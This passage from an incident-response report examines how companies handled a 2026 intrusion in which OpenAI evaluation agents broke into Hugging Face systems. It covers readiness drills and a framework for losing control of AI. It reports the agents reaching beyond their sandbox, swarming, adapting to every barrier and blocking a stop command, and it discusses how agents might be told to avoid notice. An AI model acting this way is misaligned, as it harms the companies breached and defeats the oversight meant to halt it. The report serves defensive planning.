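The victim first has to know whom to call. The 2012 guide warns that identifying an attacker can be slow and futile, and that responders should generally concentrate on containment. That is still the right priority, since Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing whose they were. But identifying the operator is more useful than usual when it would stop its agents if asked. One person could look for clues while the others work on containment. Hugging Face eventually found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence,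 and sending such names to the large AI developers might have revealed the connection sooner.

SANS advises companies to plan what they would request from the operator and what they would owe their own customers. The most useful requests would be to:

- halt every run that might be involved, and start no new ones
- keep the transcripts and the agents' files
- list the credentials the agents read and every place they copied them to
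- name the outside accounts and servers the agents used.

The operator needs a procedure too. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only about its own data. An AI developer that learns of an intrusion by unidentified agents should also check whether the agents could be its own.

### Have the fundamentals changed?

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. The SANS Internet Storm Center considers the main lessons of the July intrusion old: isolating whatever runs code, limiting credentials and watching machine accounts. SANS writes that "the playbook has not changed", only the speed. When security leaders asked Hugging Face whether its response had been the standard playbook run faster, it mostly agreed.

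NCSC expresses a similar view in the title of its November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September but had not seen them exploit any new weaknesses. The agency says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

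The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, wants more change. Its meeting on the July intrusion, attended by nearly 700 heads of security, concluded that conventional controls are still necessary but not sufficient against a system that will try any available path (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Rich Mogull, the alliance's chief analyst, told the SANS panel that swarming was the only new behaviour in July. His 90-day plan for companies includes rebuilding their incident response to handle swarms of agents.

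These positions differ less than they seem to. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the successful response to mass credential rotation, machines rebuilt from fixed images and AI-assisted timelines. The 2012 guide already included changing passwords and rebuilding systems. The NCSC's statement is mainly about preventing attacks, so it covers less of what to do once an agent is inside.

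The July intrusion supports both sides. Good practice could not have patched flaws that nobody knew about, but it could have prevented the shared credential with administrator rights over several Hugging Face clusters.

How much a company needs new procedures probably depends most on whether it runs powerful agents itself. A company that only defends against outsiders can keep most of its playbook and practise carrying it out faster. One that runs agents also has to decide who halts them, how to find notes that one run leaves for another, and when a restart is safe. Older playbooks offer little guidance on these decisions.

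Some of the reassurance is also already out of date. The Internet Storm Center said in July that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run. Mogull said in July that attackers had yet to direct such models deliberately, which was already hard to reconcile with the espionage campaign Anthropic had reported in 2025. By November, organisations in several sectors were telling the NCSC about attacks that used agents. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from early December, states that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. It doesn't contradict the November post, but its tone is noticeably less calm.

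### Exercises that would test readiness

A company can learn a lot about its playbook by timing it. SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance propose most of the exercises below, and the drill for halting every run is based on OpenAI's experience in July.

| Exercise | What staff do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend alert | Set off a harmless test alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | Whether anybody gets a page within an hour |
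| Credential rotation | Replace every credential, including those that programs use | The time until the last old credential fails, and what breaks |
| Random account | Pick one program's account | The time needed to list what it did in 90 days and what it can reach |
| Full stop | Halt every run of one evaluation | The time until the last run ends, and any run that staff missed |
| Outbound attack | Answer a call claiming that the company's agent is attacking somebody | The time needed to find and stop the right run |
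| Two incidents | Handle two serious incidents in the same week | Which jobs have to wait for the same person |

The last exercise matters because playbook writers tend to assume that the experts will be available. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive, but following that advice under pressure takes practice. On 20 July, OpenAI was still evicting agents from its own systems when it discovered its part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

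A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, is a good way to test decisions like OpenAI's choice not to stop the evaluation on 27 June, which was one of its most damaging mistakes. It won't reveal technical problems, such as a key rotation that breaks the payroll system. To simulate an agent, the organiser could announce the intruder's next step every three minutes, even if the group is still discussing the last one.

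Lee advises rehearsing against a quieter intruder than the July agents, which were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to avoid notice. An attacker might give an agent that instruction.

Companies have published very few results from exercises like these. SANS offers its readiness questions as an online checklist but doesn't store the answers, so the checklist can't show how prepared companies are. Darktrace sells AI-based security products, and its survey *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* found that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats and that few felt ready to stop them. But half of the security leaders named personalised phishing among their biggest worries, and 40% named faked voices. The survey measures how people feel, so it is weak evidence of whether they could evict an agent.

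### A plan for losing control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a framework for much larger incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The framework builds on the phases in NIST's 2012 guide. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is no use, so Gruetzemacher recommends making infrastructure more resilient beforehand. If it would be extremely costly, the response depends on the cause:

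- **Accidental loss of control**, for example when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, calls for circuit breakers. These are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge.
- **Adversarial loss of control**, in which an AI system works against people, calls for escalation. People authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

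The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, and Class 1 can include shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 means shutting down power and production. Gruetzemacher expects that this would harm billions of people and would use it only to prevent something even worse.

The July intrusion probably falls below the framework's definition of lost control, since OpenAI regained control without shutting down anything outside its own systems. If it did meet the definition, it would be Class 0. But it doesn't fit neatly into either the accidental or the adversarial category. The agents were trying to solve their tasks, not to escape human control, which makes the incident look accidental. They also adapted to every barrier, which is Gruetzemacher's main reason for treating adversarial cases differently. A quick reset was the wrong response in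 July, so responders may do better to choose between the two approaches by whether the system adapts than by what it is trying to do.

Two of the proposals would be useful at any scale. Gruetzemacher insists on removing the threat before relaxing containment, because otherwise the same conditions return, as they did when OpenAI restarted its tests. Circuit breakers should also fail safe, disconnecting the system if anything disables them. If each sandbox on OpenAI's cluster had been set to lose network access unless a separate system kept renewing permission, the agents that controlled the cluster on 19 July would have gained nothing by blocking a command to stop.

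The framework rests on argument and comparisons with stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants, not on trials with AI systems. It also leaves out detection and verification. Gruetzemacher thinks the response should still work when both are poor, but OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise, since its agents were online for eleven and a half days before an alert led anyone to stop them. A company could cheaply test the smallest part of the framework by tripping a circuit breaker during one of its own evaluations and checking whether every agent loses its connection.
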